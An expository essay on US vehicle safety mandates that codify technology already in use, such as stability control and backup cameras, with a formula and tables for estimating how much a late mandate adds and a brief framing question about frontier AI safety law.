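# Safety mandates that codify technology already in use: stability control, backup cameras and frontier AI law

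## What a codifying mandate is and how US car safety standards are made

A safety mandate legally requires every maker of a product to build in a certain protection or reach a certain level of performance. Mandates differ in how far they go beyond current industry practice. A *technology-forcing mandate* requires performance that firms cannot yet deliver, or would not deliver without the mandate. A *codifying mandate* requires every firm to do what much of the industry already does or has firmly planned to do.

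American car regulation has produced both kinds of mandate. In the early 1970s the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that sets vehicle safety standards and oversees recalls, tried to require automatic restraints, which are airbags or belts that protect occupants without their having to do anything. Hardly any car on sale had them at the time. In 2007 NHTSA required electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, on all new light vehicles by model year 2012. Manufacturers already planned to fit it to 71 percent of model year 2011 light vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007). In 2014 the agency required backup cameras on new vehicles built from May 2018. In model year 2011, 63 percent of model lines already offered one, according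 to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024).

*From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), by the Yale legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst, describes a long shift at NHTSA from forcing new technology to codifying technology already in use. Mashaw and Harfst count the stability control rule as codification, and they find "an illusory quality" in such regulation to the extent that the equipment would have spread anyway. The rule added little if manufacturers would have reached 100 percent of new vehicles by themselves two years later, but a lot if they would have stalled at 71 percent.

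### How a standard comes about

The procedure goes back to the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, under which NHTSA issues numbered Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (stability control is No. 126). The U.S. Code defines such a standard as a minimum for the performance of a vehicle or its equipment, so a manufacturer may exceed it. The section headed *Standards* requires a standard to be practicable, meet a real safety need and use objective terms. In practice, "objective" means that the standard has a test procedure with a measured result, and that the manufacturer and the agency can each run the test and get the same answer.

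Practicability covers more than engineering. In *The Meaning of Practicability and the Vehicle Safety Act* (1988), Erika Jones, then NHTSA's chief counsel, summarized how courts had interpreted the word. The agency has to weigh cost as well as benefit, with safety as the first concern, and consider whether motorists will accept the device. It may still require the development of new technology, as a federal appeals court held in *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a case about automatic restraints. In the same year, however, another appeals court faulted a standard for retreaded tires because existing retreads could not meet it and the agency had not properly studied whether the industry's best efforts would be enough. An agency that bases its rule on products already on sale can answer that objection by showing that those products meet the standard.

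A rulemaking can begin with an order from Congress, a petition from a company or safety group, or the agency's own initiative, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026). George Soodoo, a former head of the agency's Vehicle Dynamics Division, describes the next steps in *A Primer on the NHTSA Rulemaking Process*. Staff first estimate the size of the problem from police crash reports. Then they do research with systems designed to address it, devise a test and choose the pass mark. This research takes up much of the time, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Negotiated Rulemaking*, because its findings determine how strict the proposal will be.

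The next step is a preliminary regulatory impact analysis, which compares the expected safety benefits with the cost to buyers. Under regulations in the eCFR (the online Code of Federal Regulations), the Transportation Secretary's office clears the department's rulemakings. The White House Office of Management and Budget reviews the analysis. After these steps, NHTSA publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking with the draft text, the test and the compliance date. The public usually has 60 or 90 days to comment. If the agency knows too little to write a proposal, it can first publish an advance notice made up mostly of questions.

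Soodoo writes that comments backed by data get the most attention and that bare opinions have little effect. A manufacturer that thinks the pass mark is too high can send in its test results, and the agency may soften the final rule. The agency cannot tighten the rule as easily, because a stricter version needs a new notice and another round of comments. Soodoo does not draw this conclusion, but since much of the test data belongs to the firms that the rule will bind, the quickest way to settle a dispute with them seems to be to move the standard closer to what they can already do.

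After the comments, NHTSA prepares a final impact analysis, the White House office approves it, and the agency publishes the final rule. Soodoo estimates that the whole process takes about five years for a subject of medium complexity, but times vary widely. The stability control rule for light vehicles went from proposal to final rule in about seven months, while the rule for heavy vehicles took just over three years by the Eno Center's dates. Rules ordered by Congress can also be slow. The Congressional Research Service reports that NHTSA had issued only six of the 22 rules Congress demanded between 2012 and 2015 by 2022, all of them late. By a wider count that also includes a 2021 law, 38 of 57 were complete by December 2024.

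By statute, a new safety standard takes effect between 180 days and one year after NHTSA issues it, unless the agency publishes a good reason for choosing another date. For costly equipment, NHTSA may add a phase-in, which raises the share of new vehicles that must comply each year. The phase-in for stability control ran from September 2008 to September 2011, and manufacturers that got ahead of the schedule earned credits they could carry forward.

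Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet every applicable standard. No federal inspector approves a car before it goes on sale, but NHTSA tests a sample of models afterwards. If a vehicle does not comply or has a safety defect, the manufacturer must recall it, which means notifying the owners and fixing the problem for free. Mashaw and Harfst note that in some recent years recalls covered more vehicles than dealers sold new. Self-certification is another reason for the objective test, because a firm cannot certify that its cars meet a requirement it has no way to check.

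### New cars and the cars on the road

A new standard applies only to vehicles built after it takes effect, so it matters whether uptake is measured among new vehicles or across the fleet. Uptake among new vehicles is the share of current production that has the equipment, while fleet uptake is the share of all registered vehicles that have it. A mandate can bring uptake among new vehicles to 100 percent within a few years, but fleet uptake then rises slowly as old cars are scrapped.

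S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) reports a little over 16 million new registrations in 2024 and 289 million vehicles in operation. New vehicles made up between 5 and 6 percent of the fleet, and at that pace replacing all of it would take about 18 years. In practice it takes longer, because some owners keep their cars well past the average age of 12.8 years.

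The Highway Loss Data Institute, which researches insurance data, has used registration records to track the spread of stability control and rear cameras. In 2023, twelve years after stability control became compulsory on new light vehicles, it was standard or optional on 80 percent of registered vehicles. The institute expects that share to reach 95 percent in 2034. These figures slightly overstate how common stability control is, because the institute had no data on how many buyers took the option and so counted every vehicle that could have had it. For rear cameras, the institute did estimate how many buyers took the option. It estimated that 57 percent of registered vehicles had cameras in 2023, when they were standard on 98 percent of new model lines, and it expected 95 percent to have them in 2040. In a newer edition, which the National Safety Council cites, the institute forecasts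 cameras on about 78 percent of registered vehicles by 2029.

The effects of delaying a rule therefore last longer than the delay. A car built without the equipment in the last year before a mandate takes effect may stay on the road for another decade or two, and the mandate never applies to it. NHTSA's headline estimate of the lives that stability control saves in a year assumes that every light vehicle has it, so the estimate applies only once the cars without it have been replaced.

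### Three measurements

Codifying and forcing are matters of degree, and three measurements help to place a given rule.

Voluntary uptake is the share of new products that have the technology without a legal requirement. It needs measuring at two dates, when the agency proposes the rule and when manufacturers must comply. For the first date, one can count sales. Counting model lines is a poor substitute because it gives a slow-selling luxury car the same weight as a popular pickup. The 63 percent figure for cameras is a share of model lines. Nobody can observe voluntary uptake at the second date, because by then manufacturers have known about the rule for years and have adjusted to it. It has to be taken from a baseline, which is an estimate of what would have happened without the rule. NHTSA based its baseline for stability control on manufacturers' plans. Expected regulation may have influenced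 even those plans, since Congress had ordered a rule against rollovers in 2005 and manufacturers could see some requirement coming.

The pass rate is the share of existing systems that meet the new requirements unchanged. It can be low even when uptake is high. Every car on sale has headlights, but most would fail a strict enough headlight standard. Retreaded tires were an established product in the 1970s, but according to the court, current ones could not comply with the retread standard of that decade.

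The extra cost to firms already ahead is whatever the rule makes them spend on parts, redesign, testing and paperwork beyond what they would have spent anyway. When this is close to zero, the burden falls on the firms that are behind, and the leaders have little reason to object.

An invented example shows how the measurements can give different results. Suppose manufacturers in some country sell a million new cars a year, and 800,000 of them already have an alarm that sounds when the driver falls asleep. The regulator is considering two versions of a mandate. The first tests the alarm in daylight; 95 percent of existing alarms pass, and the rest need a software fix at $5 a car. The second also tests it in the dark, where only 10 percent pass and the rest need an infrared camera at $60 a car. Equipping a car that has no alarm costs $100 under the first version and $160 under the second.

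| | Daylight test only | Daylight and darkness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary uptake at proposal | 80% | 80% |
| Pass rate of existing alarms | 95% | 10% |
| Yearly cost for cars that already have an alarm | $0.2 million | $43.2 million |
| Yearly cost for cars that have none | $20 million | $32 million |

The two versions have the same voluntary uptake, so by that measure both look like codification. By pass rate, the version with the night test is technology-forcing, and more than half of its total cost falls on cars whose makers had already adopted the alarm voluntarily. The reverse is also possible. If only 5 percent of new cars had the alarm and every alarm passed, engineers would have nothing to invent, but the rule would still change 95 percent of production.

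### The question about AI law

Voluntary uptake and the pass rate can also be measured for laws on artificial intelligence. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, and each law sets its own threshold for who counts. Several of these companies published frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and limit severe risks from their models, before legislators began to require them. Voluntary uptake here is the share of developers that had a framework without a legal duty, and the pass rate is the share of existing frameworks that would satisfy the law as they stand. Alignment methods are techniques for making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Some of them noticeably reduce a model's capability or take noticeable money or time, so a developer with competitors close behind has an obvious motive to do without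 them. The question is whether frontier AI law mostly writes into law what the leading developers already do, and whether it could require alignment methods with these drawbacks that developers have not chosen to adopt.

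## How to calculate what a late mandate adds

A mandate that takes effect when most new cars already have the equipment changes only the cars that manufacturers would otherwise have built without that equipment. To calculate the mandate's benefit, we have to estimate how many such cars they would have built each model year, and for how many years.

### The formula

The attributable benefit of a mandate is the part of a technology's benefit that would not have occurred without the rule. For equipment on new vehicles the formula is

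A = Σ (Rₜ − Vₜ) × L

- A is the attributable benefit, in lives or any other unit.
- t is the model year, and Σ means adding up the results for every model year from the first in which the rule applies.
- Rₜ is required uptake, the share of that year's vehicles that must have the equipment.
- Vₜ is voluntary uptake, the share that would have had it anyway. If Vₜ is higher than Rₜ, the gap counts as zero.
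- L is the lifetime benefit of equipping one full model year: the lives saved between showroom and scrapyard if all of that year's vehicles have the equipment, compared with none.

Rₜ stands in the text of the rule, and L comes from crash data. Disputes about late mandates are mostly disputes about Vₜ.

For stability control, one can take L from NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis FMVSS No. 126 Electronic Stability Control Systems* (2007). The agency multiplied deaths in crashes that the technology could affect by the share of those deaths it would prevent. For the low estimate, it counted 15,197 deaths a year in single-vehicle crashes and assumed that stability control would prevent 35 percent of them, or 5,319. For the high estimate, it kept 35 percent for cars but used 67 percent for light trucks (including pickups, SUVs and vans). It also assumed that stability control would prevent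 38 percent of deaths in certain multi-vehicle crashes in which a light truck was at fault. These changes raise the estimate to 9,611 lives saved a year.

These are annual figures for a fleet in which every vehicle has stability control, but they can be used for L. The fleet in any calendar year includes cars of every age. If sales and crash risk stay constant, the number of lives saved across that fleet in one year equals the number saved by one model year over its whole life.

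In reality, sales fell sharply as the rule was coming into effect. The Highway Loss Data Institute counted 12.0 million model year 2007 vehicles registered in 2007, but only 6.9 million model year 2009 vehicles in 2009. L falls in proportion to the number of vehicles in a model year.

The effectiveness figures are also open to doubt. According to the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, 15 international studies found that stability control reduces the risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash by 30 to 50 percent for ordinary cars. In *The effects of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) on fatal crash rates*, af Wåhlberg and Dorn (2024) object that such estimates do not control for who buys the equipment or for drivers taking more risks once they have it. They expect the effect in the whole population to be smaller. If L is half of what NHTSA believed, the technology's total benefit and the part attributable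 to the rule both halve, so the rule's share stays the same.

### Stability control with a frozen baseline

NHTSA estimated that 10 percent of model year 2003 vehicles and 29 percent of model year 2006 vehicles had stability control. In the summer of 2006, manufacturers planned to install it in 71 percent of model year 2011 vehicles, and NHTSA used that figure as its baseline. It credited the rule only with the increase from 71 to 100 percent, which it estimated would save 1,547 to 2,534 lives a year. It attributed the rest of the 5,319 to 9,611 lives that stability control would save each year to the manufacturers' own plans.

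Mashaw and Harfst object to the words "a year", because the agency could claim this credit annually only if manufacturers would have stopped at 71 percent forever. In the formula, NHTSA held Vₜ at 71 for every later model year, which kept the gap at 29 points. Mashaw and Harfst find this implausible because Ford had already announced that it would fit stability control to all its vehicles, the system was cheap, and a manufacturer that left it out when nearly all its rivals had it would have invited product liability suits. Extrapolating the trend, they conclude that the industry would have reached full uptake on its own between 2012 and 2015. They admit that this is uncertain, because NHTSA treats the manufacturers' plans as trade secrets and did not show them the figures.

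A straight-line projection falls in the later part of their range. Uptake rose from 29 percent in model year 2006 to 71 percent in 2011, an average of 8.4 points a year. At that pace, it would reach 100 percent between model years 2014 and 2015. To reach that level by 2012, manufacturers would have had to add 29 points in one year.

### Stability control with a moving baseline

Suppose that without the rule, uptake would have been 71 percent in model year 2011, then 80, 90, 97 and 100 percent in the next four model years. The 71 percent figure comes from the manufacturers' plans, and the others are assumptions. The rule required 95 percent in model year 2011 and 100 percent from 2012.

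| Model year | Required | Voluntary (assumed after 2011) | Gap | Lives saved over the life of that year's vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 95% | 71% | 24 points | 1,280–2,310 |
| 2012 | 100% | 80% | 20 points | 1,060–1,920 |
| 2013 | 100% | 90% | 10 points | 530–960 |
| 2014 | 100% | 97% | 3 points | 160–290 |
| 2015 | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 0 |
| Total | | | 57 points | 3,030–5,480 |

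The gaps add up to 57 percent of one model year. On these assumptions, the rule saves roughly 3,000 to 5,500 lives over the two decades or so that the affected vehicles stay on the road. That is about twice the number of lives NHTSA claimed the rule would save each year. It is still a large number for a rule that cost little, but it is a one-time gain.

Among other simplifications, the calculation leaves out the first two years of the phase-in, when the rule required 55 and then 75 percent. If voluntary uptake had risen steadily between the known figures, it would have been about 54 and 63 percent in those years. Including them raises the total from 57 to about 70 percent of a model year.

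It also uses industry averages, although the rule bound each manufacturer separately. If one company equips all its vehicles and another of the same size equips half, their average meets a 75 percent requirement, but the second company still has to equip another quarter of its vehicles. Adding up the gaps company by company would give a larger total, but it requires the plans that NHTSA kept confidential.

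The calculation also assumes that manufacturers do exactly what the rule requires. In model year 2010, when the requirement was 75 percent, stability control was standard on 91 percent of model lines and optional on another 4 percent, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute. These figures count model lines rather than sales, but the margin is wide enough to suggest that manufacturers were well ahead of schedule. The figures fit two explanations. Manufacturers may have moved faster than their 2006 plans for reasons unrelated to the rule, in which case the rule added less. Or they may have moved early because the rule gave them credits toward later years for doing so, in which case it added more.

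The largest uncertainty is the path of voluntary uptake. The next table changes only that and adds up the gaps through model year 2025.

| Voluntary uptake from model year 2011 | Sum of gaps, as a share of one model year | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 71%, then 100% from 2012 | 24% | 1,280–2,310 |
| 71, 80, 90, 97, then 100% | 57% | 3,030–5,480 |
| 60, 70, 80, 90, 97, then 100% | 98% | 5,210–9,420 |
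| 71, 80, then 90% for good | 174% | 9,260–16,720 |
| 71% for good | 430% | 22,870–41,330 |

The path that starts at 60 percent allows for the possibility that manufacturers planned 71 percent partly because they expected a rule. That alone would nearly double the benefit credited to the rule. The path that stops at 90 percent matters more, because its gap never closes and each new model year adds another 530 to 960 lives saved. The estimate therefore depends heavily on what the last tenth of the market would have done without the rule.

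### Whether the last tenth would have followed

The frozen baseline has some merit. NHTSA had direct evidence of manufacturers' intentions up to model year 2011 and none after that, and Mashaw and Harfst report that the agency declines to predict voluntary behavior without such evidence. They consider this a flaw, but an agency that accepted every forecast of future adoption would have trouble justifying any rule, since manufacturers could always promise to adopt the technology voluntarily. The 71 percent figure was the best available for model year 2011, but NHTSA was wrong to carry it forward indefinitely.

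Uptake can also stall. Antilock brakes, which stability control builds on, have been sold continuously in the United States since model year 1985, and NHTSA never required them on their own. Yet NHTSA's cost figures imply that about one passenger car in seven would still have lacked them in model year 2011. Many manufacturers promised to make automatic emergency braking standard on most of their vehicles by 2022, but the Highway Loss Data Institute reports that in model year 2023 it was standard on 78 percent of model lines and optional on another 10 percent.

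Side airbags, by contrast, are not required by any federal rule, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute. Like stability control, they arrived in model year 1995, and by model year 2010 driver side airbags were standard on 92 percent of model lines, almost the same share as stability control. But they don't clearly show what a market does by itself. According to Mashaw and Harfst, manufacturers made a joint commitment on side-impact protection in 2003, and in 2007 NHTSA adopted a crash test that in practice called for such airbags.

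Sweden provides the best evidence that stability control could become nearly universal without a legal requirement. In mid-2003 the government, insurers and the car industry began encouraging buyers to choose it. The share of new cars fitted with it rose from about 15 percent to over 90 percent in four years. RoadSafe's *Choose ESC* gives 93 percent for the first half of 2007, and slides from the Swedish Road Administration (2008) give 97.3 percent by October 2008. The European Commission dates the crossing of 90 percent a little earlier, to 2006. The European Union did not make the system compulsory on new cars until 2014, according to SWOV.

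The Swedish figures make the last steps of the illustration look reasonable, since Sweden went from 93 to 97 percent in little more than a year. Comparing Sweden with other countries suggests that a technology has no single natural rate of spread. In the first half of 2007, when Sweden was at 93 percent, RoadSafe put Spain at 55 percent, Britain at 45 and Italy at 41. None of the four countries had a mandate in force. Icy roads may explain some of the difference, but Swedish institutions' efforts to create demand probably explain much of it.

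The baseline in the formula needs to specify what the government would do without the rule. A mandate may add a good deal compared with government inaction, but it would add much less compared with a campaign like Sweden's. The American baseline included no such campaign, so Sweden's experience is better evidence of what another policy could have achieved than of what American manufacturers would have done on their own.

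### Why the cost-benefit ratio hardly changes

A higher baseline reduces both the benefits and the costs of a rule, so it does not make the rule look like a poor bargain. A manufacturer that would have installed the equipment anyway would also have paid for it.

NHTSA put the cost of the stability control rule at $985 million for a year's production of 17 million vehicles, an average of $58 each. It estimated a net cost of less than $450,000 per life saved, counting injuries as fractions of a life. Valuing each prevented death at $3.75 million, it estimated net benefits of $5.6 billion to $11.4 billion.

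Suppose voluntary uptake would have been 85.5 percent instead of 71, which halves the gap to full uptake. The cost then falls by half to about $493 million, the lives saved to between 774 and 1,267, and the net benefits to between $2.8 billion and $5.7 billion. The cost per life saved does not change. A rule that equips the last 1 percent of vehicles can have the same low cost per life saved as one that equips 90 percent, so this ratio cannot show whether a rule changed much.

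The totals can mislead for the same reason. According to Mashaw and Harfst, the White House budget office reports agencies' estimates to Congress without analyzing them further. The stability control rule accounts for over half of the benefits in those reports from all NHTSA's major rules in the decade to 2013. If the baseline should have risen to 100 percent by 2015, manufacturers would deserve the credit for most of that annual benefit.

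All this assumes that the vehicles still without the equipment resemble the rest. If they differ, the ratio changes, as it does in NHTSA's own numbers. The agency's totals imply that manufacturers planned to fit stability control to about 77 percent of light trucks in model year 2011, but only about 65 percent of cars. Cars also cost more to equip, because almost all light trucks already had antilock brakes. A vehicle with antilock brakes needed only $111 of additional equipment, while one without them needed $479.

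Dividing NHTSA's vehicle costs by the lives it expected to save gives about $765,000 per life for cars and between $165,000 and $436,000 for light trucks. These figures are rougher than the agency's own because they ignore injuries and savings on property damage. If manufacturers had voluntarily put stability control in every light truck, the rule would have changed only cars. The cost per life would then have been higher than the combined figure of roughly $390,000 to $640,000, but still far below $3.75 million.

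The European Commission cites a Norwegian analysis in which the benefits of stability control were about four times its cost if it spread gradually as owners bought new cars, but only 0.4 times its cost if it was retrofitted to all cars. No American rule proposed retrofitting, but the comparison shows how much the benefit-cost ratio depends on which vehicles get the technology last.

### Lives saved by a technology and by a rule

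NHTSA's best-known statistics on the subject measure the lives saved by technologies. In *Lives saved by vehicle safety technologies*, Kahane (2015) updated a 2004 study for the agency and extended the count through 2012. His statistical model covers virtually all the life-saving technologies that manufacturers introduced in cars and light trucks between about 1960 and 2010, and it estimates that they saved more than 600,000 lives. Stability control accounts for almost 6,200 of those, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*.

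Kahane counted compulsory equipment together with equipment that manufacturers installed before a standard required it and improvements that no standard ever required. For example, *NHTSA: Safer vehicles have saved 600K lives*, in Safety+Health, reports that the study credits lap belts with saving 115 lives in 1960, six years before Congress passed the law under which NHTSA sets standards. The study's figure for all technologies in 2012 is 27,621 lives.

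For stability control, the 6,200 lives include those saved by equipped vehicles built before September 2008, when no federal rule required the system. Among vehicles built after the phase-in began that month, the formula counts only those that would not have had stability control without the mandate. The study is a reasonable guide to L, the benefit of the equipment, but it was not designed to estimate Vₜ. Anyone who credits regulation with the study's totals is assuming that Vₜ was zero throughout.

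Mashaw and Harfst interpret the same research differently. They conclude that nearly 75 percent of the fall in driving risk would have happened without NHTSA's standards, largely because of factors other than vehicle technology.

### How much sooner the fleet fills up

A mandate's effect can also be expressed as how many years sooner nearly every vehicle on the road would have the feature. In 2015, the Highway Loss Data Institute estimated this for several crash-avoidance features. It fitted a statistical model to past registrations, projected each feature forward, and then assumed that every new vehicle would have the feature from model year 2016. For front crash prevention, which warns of a collision ahead or brakes automatically, the assumed mandate moved the date at which 95 percent of registered vehicles would have the feature from 2045 to 2039. That six-year gain was the largest for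 any feature in the comparison, which did not include stability control because it was already compulsory.

Three years earlier, the institute had found a much larger effect for nearly the same equipment. Its 2012 edition projected that forward collision warning would reach 95 percent of the fleet around 2050 without a mandate, but in 2034 if all new vehicles had it from model year 2013, a gain of about 16 years. Between the two estimates, the share of new model lines offering the feature as standard or optional equipment rose from 12 percent in model year 2010 to 42 percent in model year 2014. In the later estimate, the projected date without a mandate was five years earlier and the date with one was five years later. Three years of that delay came from the hypothetical rule's later start, and the other two presumably came from a new assumption that owners would keep their cars longer.

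Slower scrapping may also explain why the institute has pushed back its forecast for stability control. In the 2012 edition, it expected 95 percent of registered vehicles to have the technology by 2029. It moved that date to 2032 in the 2015 edition and to 2034 in the 2024 edition.

In the stability control illustration, the vehicles that the rule changed in model years 2011 to 2014 equal 57 percent of one year's production, which is itself 5 or 6 percent of the fleet. On those assumptions, the rule never raised the share of vehicles on the road with stability control by more than about three percentage points, and that difference shrinks as owners scrap those vehicles.

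## Why regulators wait until a technology is common

NHTSA waited until manufacturers had the technology, or could easily get it, before issuing each of its eight major safety rules of 2003 to 2013, even though a rule changes fewer vehicles the longer the agency waits. Mashaw and Harfst explain this as an adaptation to courts, presidents and Congress. In their account, NHTSA began by trying to force manufacturers to adopt new technology, lost in court, and by the mid-1980s had largely given up on important new rules and turned to recalls. When Congress pushed it back into rulemaking, mostly after 2000, it issued rules that manufacturers had little reason to fight.

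In its early years, the agency also codified technology already in use. Congress told it to base its first standards on existing standards for government vehicles. NHTSA later identified 18 life-saving car technologies associated with its standards, and 14 of them were already in at least half of new cars when the relevant standard took effect. More ambitious rules mostly disappeared after the 1970s. The agency's two biggest attempts, automatic restraints for cars and antilock brakes for trucks, both went badly in court.

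### Courts that wanted proof from the road

The 1966 Act lets a company challenge a standard before anyone has tried to comply with it, so judges have to decide whether the standard is practicable without that experience. In the 1970s they asked NHTSA for evidence from real-world use, which hardly exists for a technology that few vehicles have. Courts decided ten challenges to NHTSA's rules between 1968 and 1978, and NHTSA lost six. An industry executive reportedly said that manufacturers fought even minor proposals because an agency busy with small matters would never get to major ones.

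In the automatic restraint case of 1972, the court threw out most of the rule because the test was not objective enough. Its objection did not cover the ignition interlock, which the rule also allowed and which kept a car from starting until people buckled up. NHTSA had opposed the interlock at first but added it after President Nixon met with Ford officials. Manufacturers installed it in model year 1974 cars, and drivers were furious. Congress banned it in 1974, although safety advocates estimated it might save 10,000 lives a year.

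Courts were much more generous about recalls. NHTSA could establish a defect by showing more than a trivial number of failures in a safety-related part, even if it could not explain the failures or point to an accident. Congress strengthened the recall power in the same law that banned the interlock. Manufacturers recalled about 162 million vehicles and pieces of equipment for safety defects from 1966 to 1985, and about 641 million in the next 30 years. But a 2008 study funded by Congress attributed only 2.4 percent of accidents to vehicle failure. NHTSA had shifted toward recalls, the power that was easiest to use, without good evidence that they saved many lives.

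### Antilock brakes for trucks

The truck brake case shows most clearly how demanding evidence can prevent it from appearing. In 1970, after three years of concern about heavy-vehicle accidents, NHTSA announced that trucks would have to stop from 60 miles an hour within about 217 feet without locking their wheels. It expected manufacturers to use antilock brakes, which were common on commercial aircraft but not on motor vehicles. The industry resisted, and NHTSA lengthened the permitted distance to 245 feet in 1971, 258 in 1974, 277 in 1975 and 293 in 1976.

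The truck manufacturer PACCAR and others sued at the start of 1975, arguing that parts of the standard were not objective, reasonable or practicable. In *PACCAR v. NHTSA* (1978), a federal appeals court agreed. It held that NHTSA needed more convincing data on how safe and reliable vehicles with antilock brakes were in actual use before it could enforce a standard requiring those brakes.

The judges described their ruling as limited, but American manufacturers had been making antilock systems largely because of the standard. Production at one of them, A-C Sparkplug, fell from about 180,000 units a year before the decision to about 500 a year by 1984. Caution about the brakes of a loaded truck is understandable, but a rule covering a small share of new trucks might have produced the missing data at limited risk. NHTSA could not enforce a requirement to install antilock brakes, however, until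 it had that data.

The evidence eventually came from outside the court's jurisdiction. By 1991, manufacturers had put 1.5 million antilock units into use in Europe and 900,000 in Australia, and they reported that the systems were generally reliable. Congress ordered NHTSA to revisit the subject, and in 1995 the agency issued a standard that effectively required the same technology as a European directive. The agency relaxed the stopping distances again and assured the industry that the new rule differed from the one the court had rejected.

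In 2009 NHTSA shortened the required stopping distances for tractor-trailers by 30 percent, to 250 feet for nearly all of them, about what it had proposed in 1971. Manufacturers had until 2011 or 2013 to comply, depending on the number of axles, and the agency said they could do so with existing technology.

### White House review and the safety of doing nothing

The White House began reviewing the costs and benefits of safety standards in the mid-1970s, and President Reagan made the review far more demanding in 1981. The review, which does not cover recalls, favors common equipment. Once a technology is on sale, the agency can find out what it costs and estimate from crash records how many lives it saves, whereas for an untried technology it has to guess at both. The cost per life saved also barely changes when most cars already have the equipment, as the stability control calculation showed.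 A late rule therefore looks about as cost-effective as an early one, and the estimates behind it are more reliable.

Regulators can also avoid a decision by asking for more analysis. An NHTSA engineer described one case to Marissa Golden, a professor who interviewed agency staff about the Reagan years. The agency's head, Raymond Peck, kept sending back a proposal for child-resistant hooks in rear seats, which would have cost a dollar per car, and asking for a hook that cost 97 cents. Nearly a third of the professional staff left in this period, mostly because they expected layoffs.

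Courts can do little when an agency never decides, but they can review a decision to cancel a finished rule. The Supreme Court did so in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), which concerned a later version of the automatic restraint standard. That version let manufacturers choose the technology, and they had chosen automatic seat belts that occupants could unbuckle. NHTSA rescinded the standard in 1981, arguing that many people would unbuckle the belts. The Court found the decision arbitrary, partly because NHTSA had not explained why it could not require airbags, or automatic belts that do not unbuckle.

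*State Farm* protects only final rules. The Reagan administration could easily drop its predecessor's unfinished proposals, and NHTSA's procedures had become so slow that even an eager administrator struggled to complete a rule within one presidential term. A rule that needs years of research and argument is more likely to be unfinished when the next president takes office, which gives an agency another reason to choose equipment that manufacturers already accept.

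### Deadlines from Congress

Between 1991 and 2012 Congress passed eight laws directing NHTSA to work on new safety standards, usually by a deadline. Seven of the eight major rules responded directly to such orders, and the remaining one, on truck stopping distances, was closely related to another. Congress kept the practicability requirement, the cost-benefit analysis and the right to sue before complying. An agency that has to issue a rule quickly and then defend it with evidence will naturally choose equipment for which the evidence already exists.

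Congress has sometimes explicitly favored technology already in use. In a 1991 law, it told NHTSA to consider the antilock brake systems manufacturers had already adopted if the agency decided to require antilock brakes on passenger cars. A later law required an interlock between the brake and the transmission, which 80 percent of cars already had. Manufacturers had promised NHTSA to install it, and Congress expected 98 percent of cars to have it before the requirement took effect.

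Congress wanted NHTSA to consider requiring power windows that reverse when they hit an obstruction, to protect children. The agency had already required safer switches and found few deaths or serious injuries left to prevent. In 2009 it proposed to require automatic reversal only on windows that close fully at one touch, and essentially all of those already had it. NHTSA estimated both the costs and the benefits at zero. Members of Congress were indignant, and the agency withdrew the proposal in 2011. The case is extreme, but it shows that the number of rules an agency issues on time is a poor measure of what those rules accomplish.

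### Evidence that only use can provide

Some of the delay would remain even if judges and presidents were more patient, because a safety standard needs a test that gives consistent results, and such a test is hard to write while the product is still changing. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) gives electric vehicles as an example. NHTSA first asked the public in 1991 what standards electric vehicles might need, proposed one in 1998 and issued it in 2010. The standard requires that batteries not leak, break loose or electrocute rescuers, but NHTSA was still working on the risk of battery fires more than a decade later.

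A detailed standard can also keep a better device off the market. European drivers have been able to buy cameras and screens in place of side mirrors since 2016, but in 2022 American drivers still could not, because the federal standard is written for mirrors. The GW Regulatory Studies Center therefore favors detailed standards for established technologies and recalls for those that are changing fast. This is a reasonable case for waiting until engineers can write a test, but it does not explain why an agency would wait until most manufacturers have adopted the technology, since a few thousand cars may be enough to develop one.

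In *The Road to Optimal Safety*, Fodouop (2023) rejects the wait-and-see approach to automated driving. In 2021, after crashes involving automated driving had killed ten people in five years, NHTSA ordered companies to report such crashes, but the order set no safety requirements. Fodouop accepts that a standard can be too strict as well as too lax, because a strict one may delay cars that would be safer than human drivers. Fodouop proposes using the cars' own recordings and simulations to revise the standards after each crash. That could considerably shorten the wait for field data but not remove it, because cars would still have to crash on the road before NHTSA learned anything.

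### How the later rules followed the industry

Mashaw and Harfst closely examine five of the eight major rules, including the one on stability control, whose technical requirements 98 percent of existing systems already met. These five account for 92 to 94 percent of the benefits that the White House budget office reported for all eight. The other three covered roof strength, head restraints, and shoulder belts for the rear center seat, and there is weaker evidence that they codified technology already in use.

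| Rule | What already existed | Estimated yearly benefits | Estimated yearly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side impact (2007) | A promise by manufacturers to meet new crash criteria in all their vehicles by 2009 | $0.74–1.06 billion | $0.40–1.05 billion |
| Truck stopping distance (2009) | Brakes capable of the shorter distances | $1.25–1.52 billion | $0.02–0.16 billion |
| Ejection mitigation (2011) | Plans for suitable airbags in 55% of model year 2011 vehicles | $1.50–2.38 billion | $0.42–1.37 billion |
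| Tire pressure warning (2005) | A basic system in some cars and better ones in development | $1.01–1.32 billion | $0.94–2.28 billion |

The side impact rule built on the industry's joint commitment of 2003 and extended protection to the front passenger as well as the driver, and to the chest and abdomen as well as the head. But in 2002, 38 percent of passenger cars already had side airbags that covered those parts of the body. NHTSA cut the time to comply to two years, and manufacturers generally supported the schedule, though they later asked for more time and got it.

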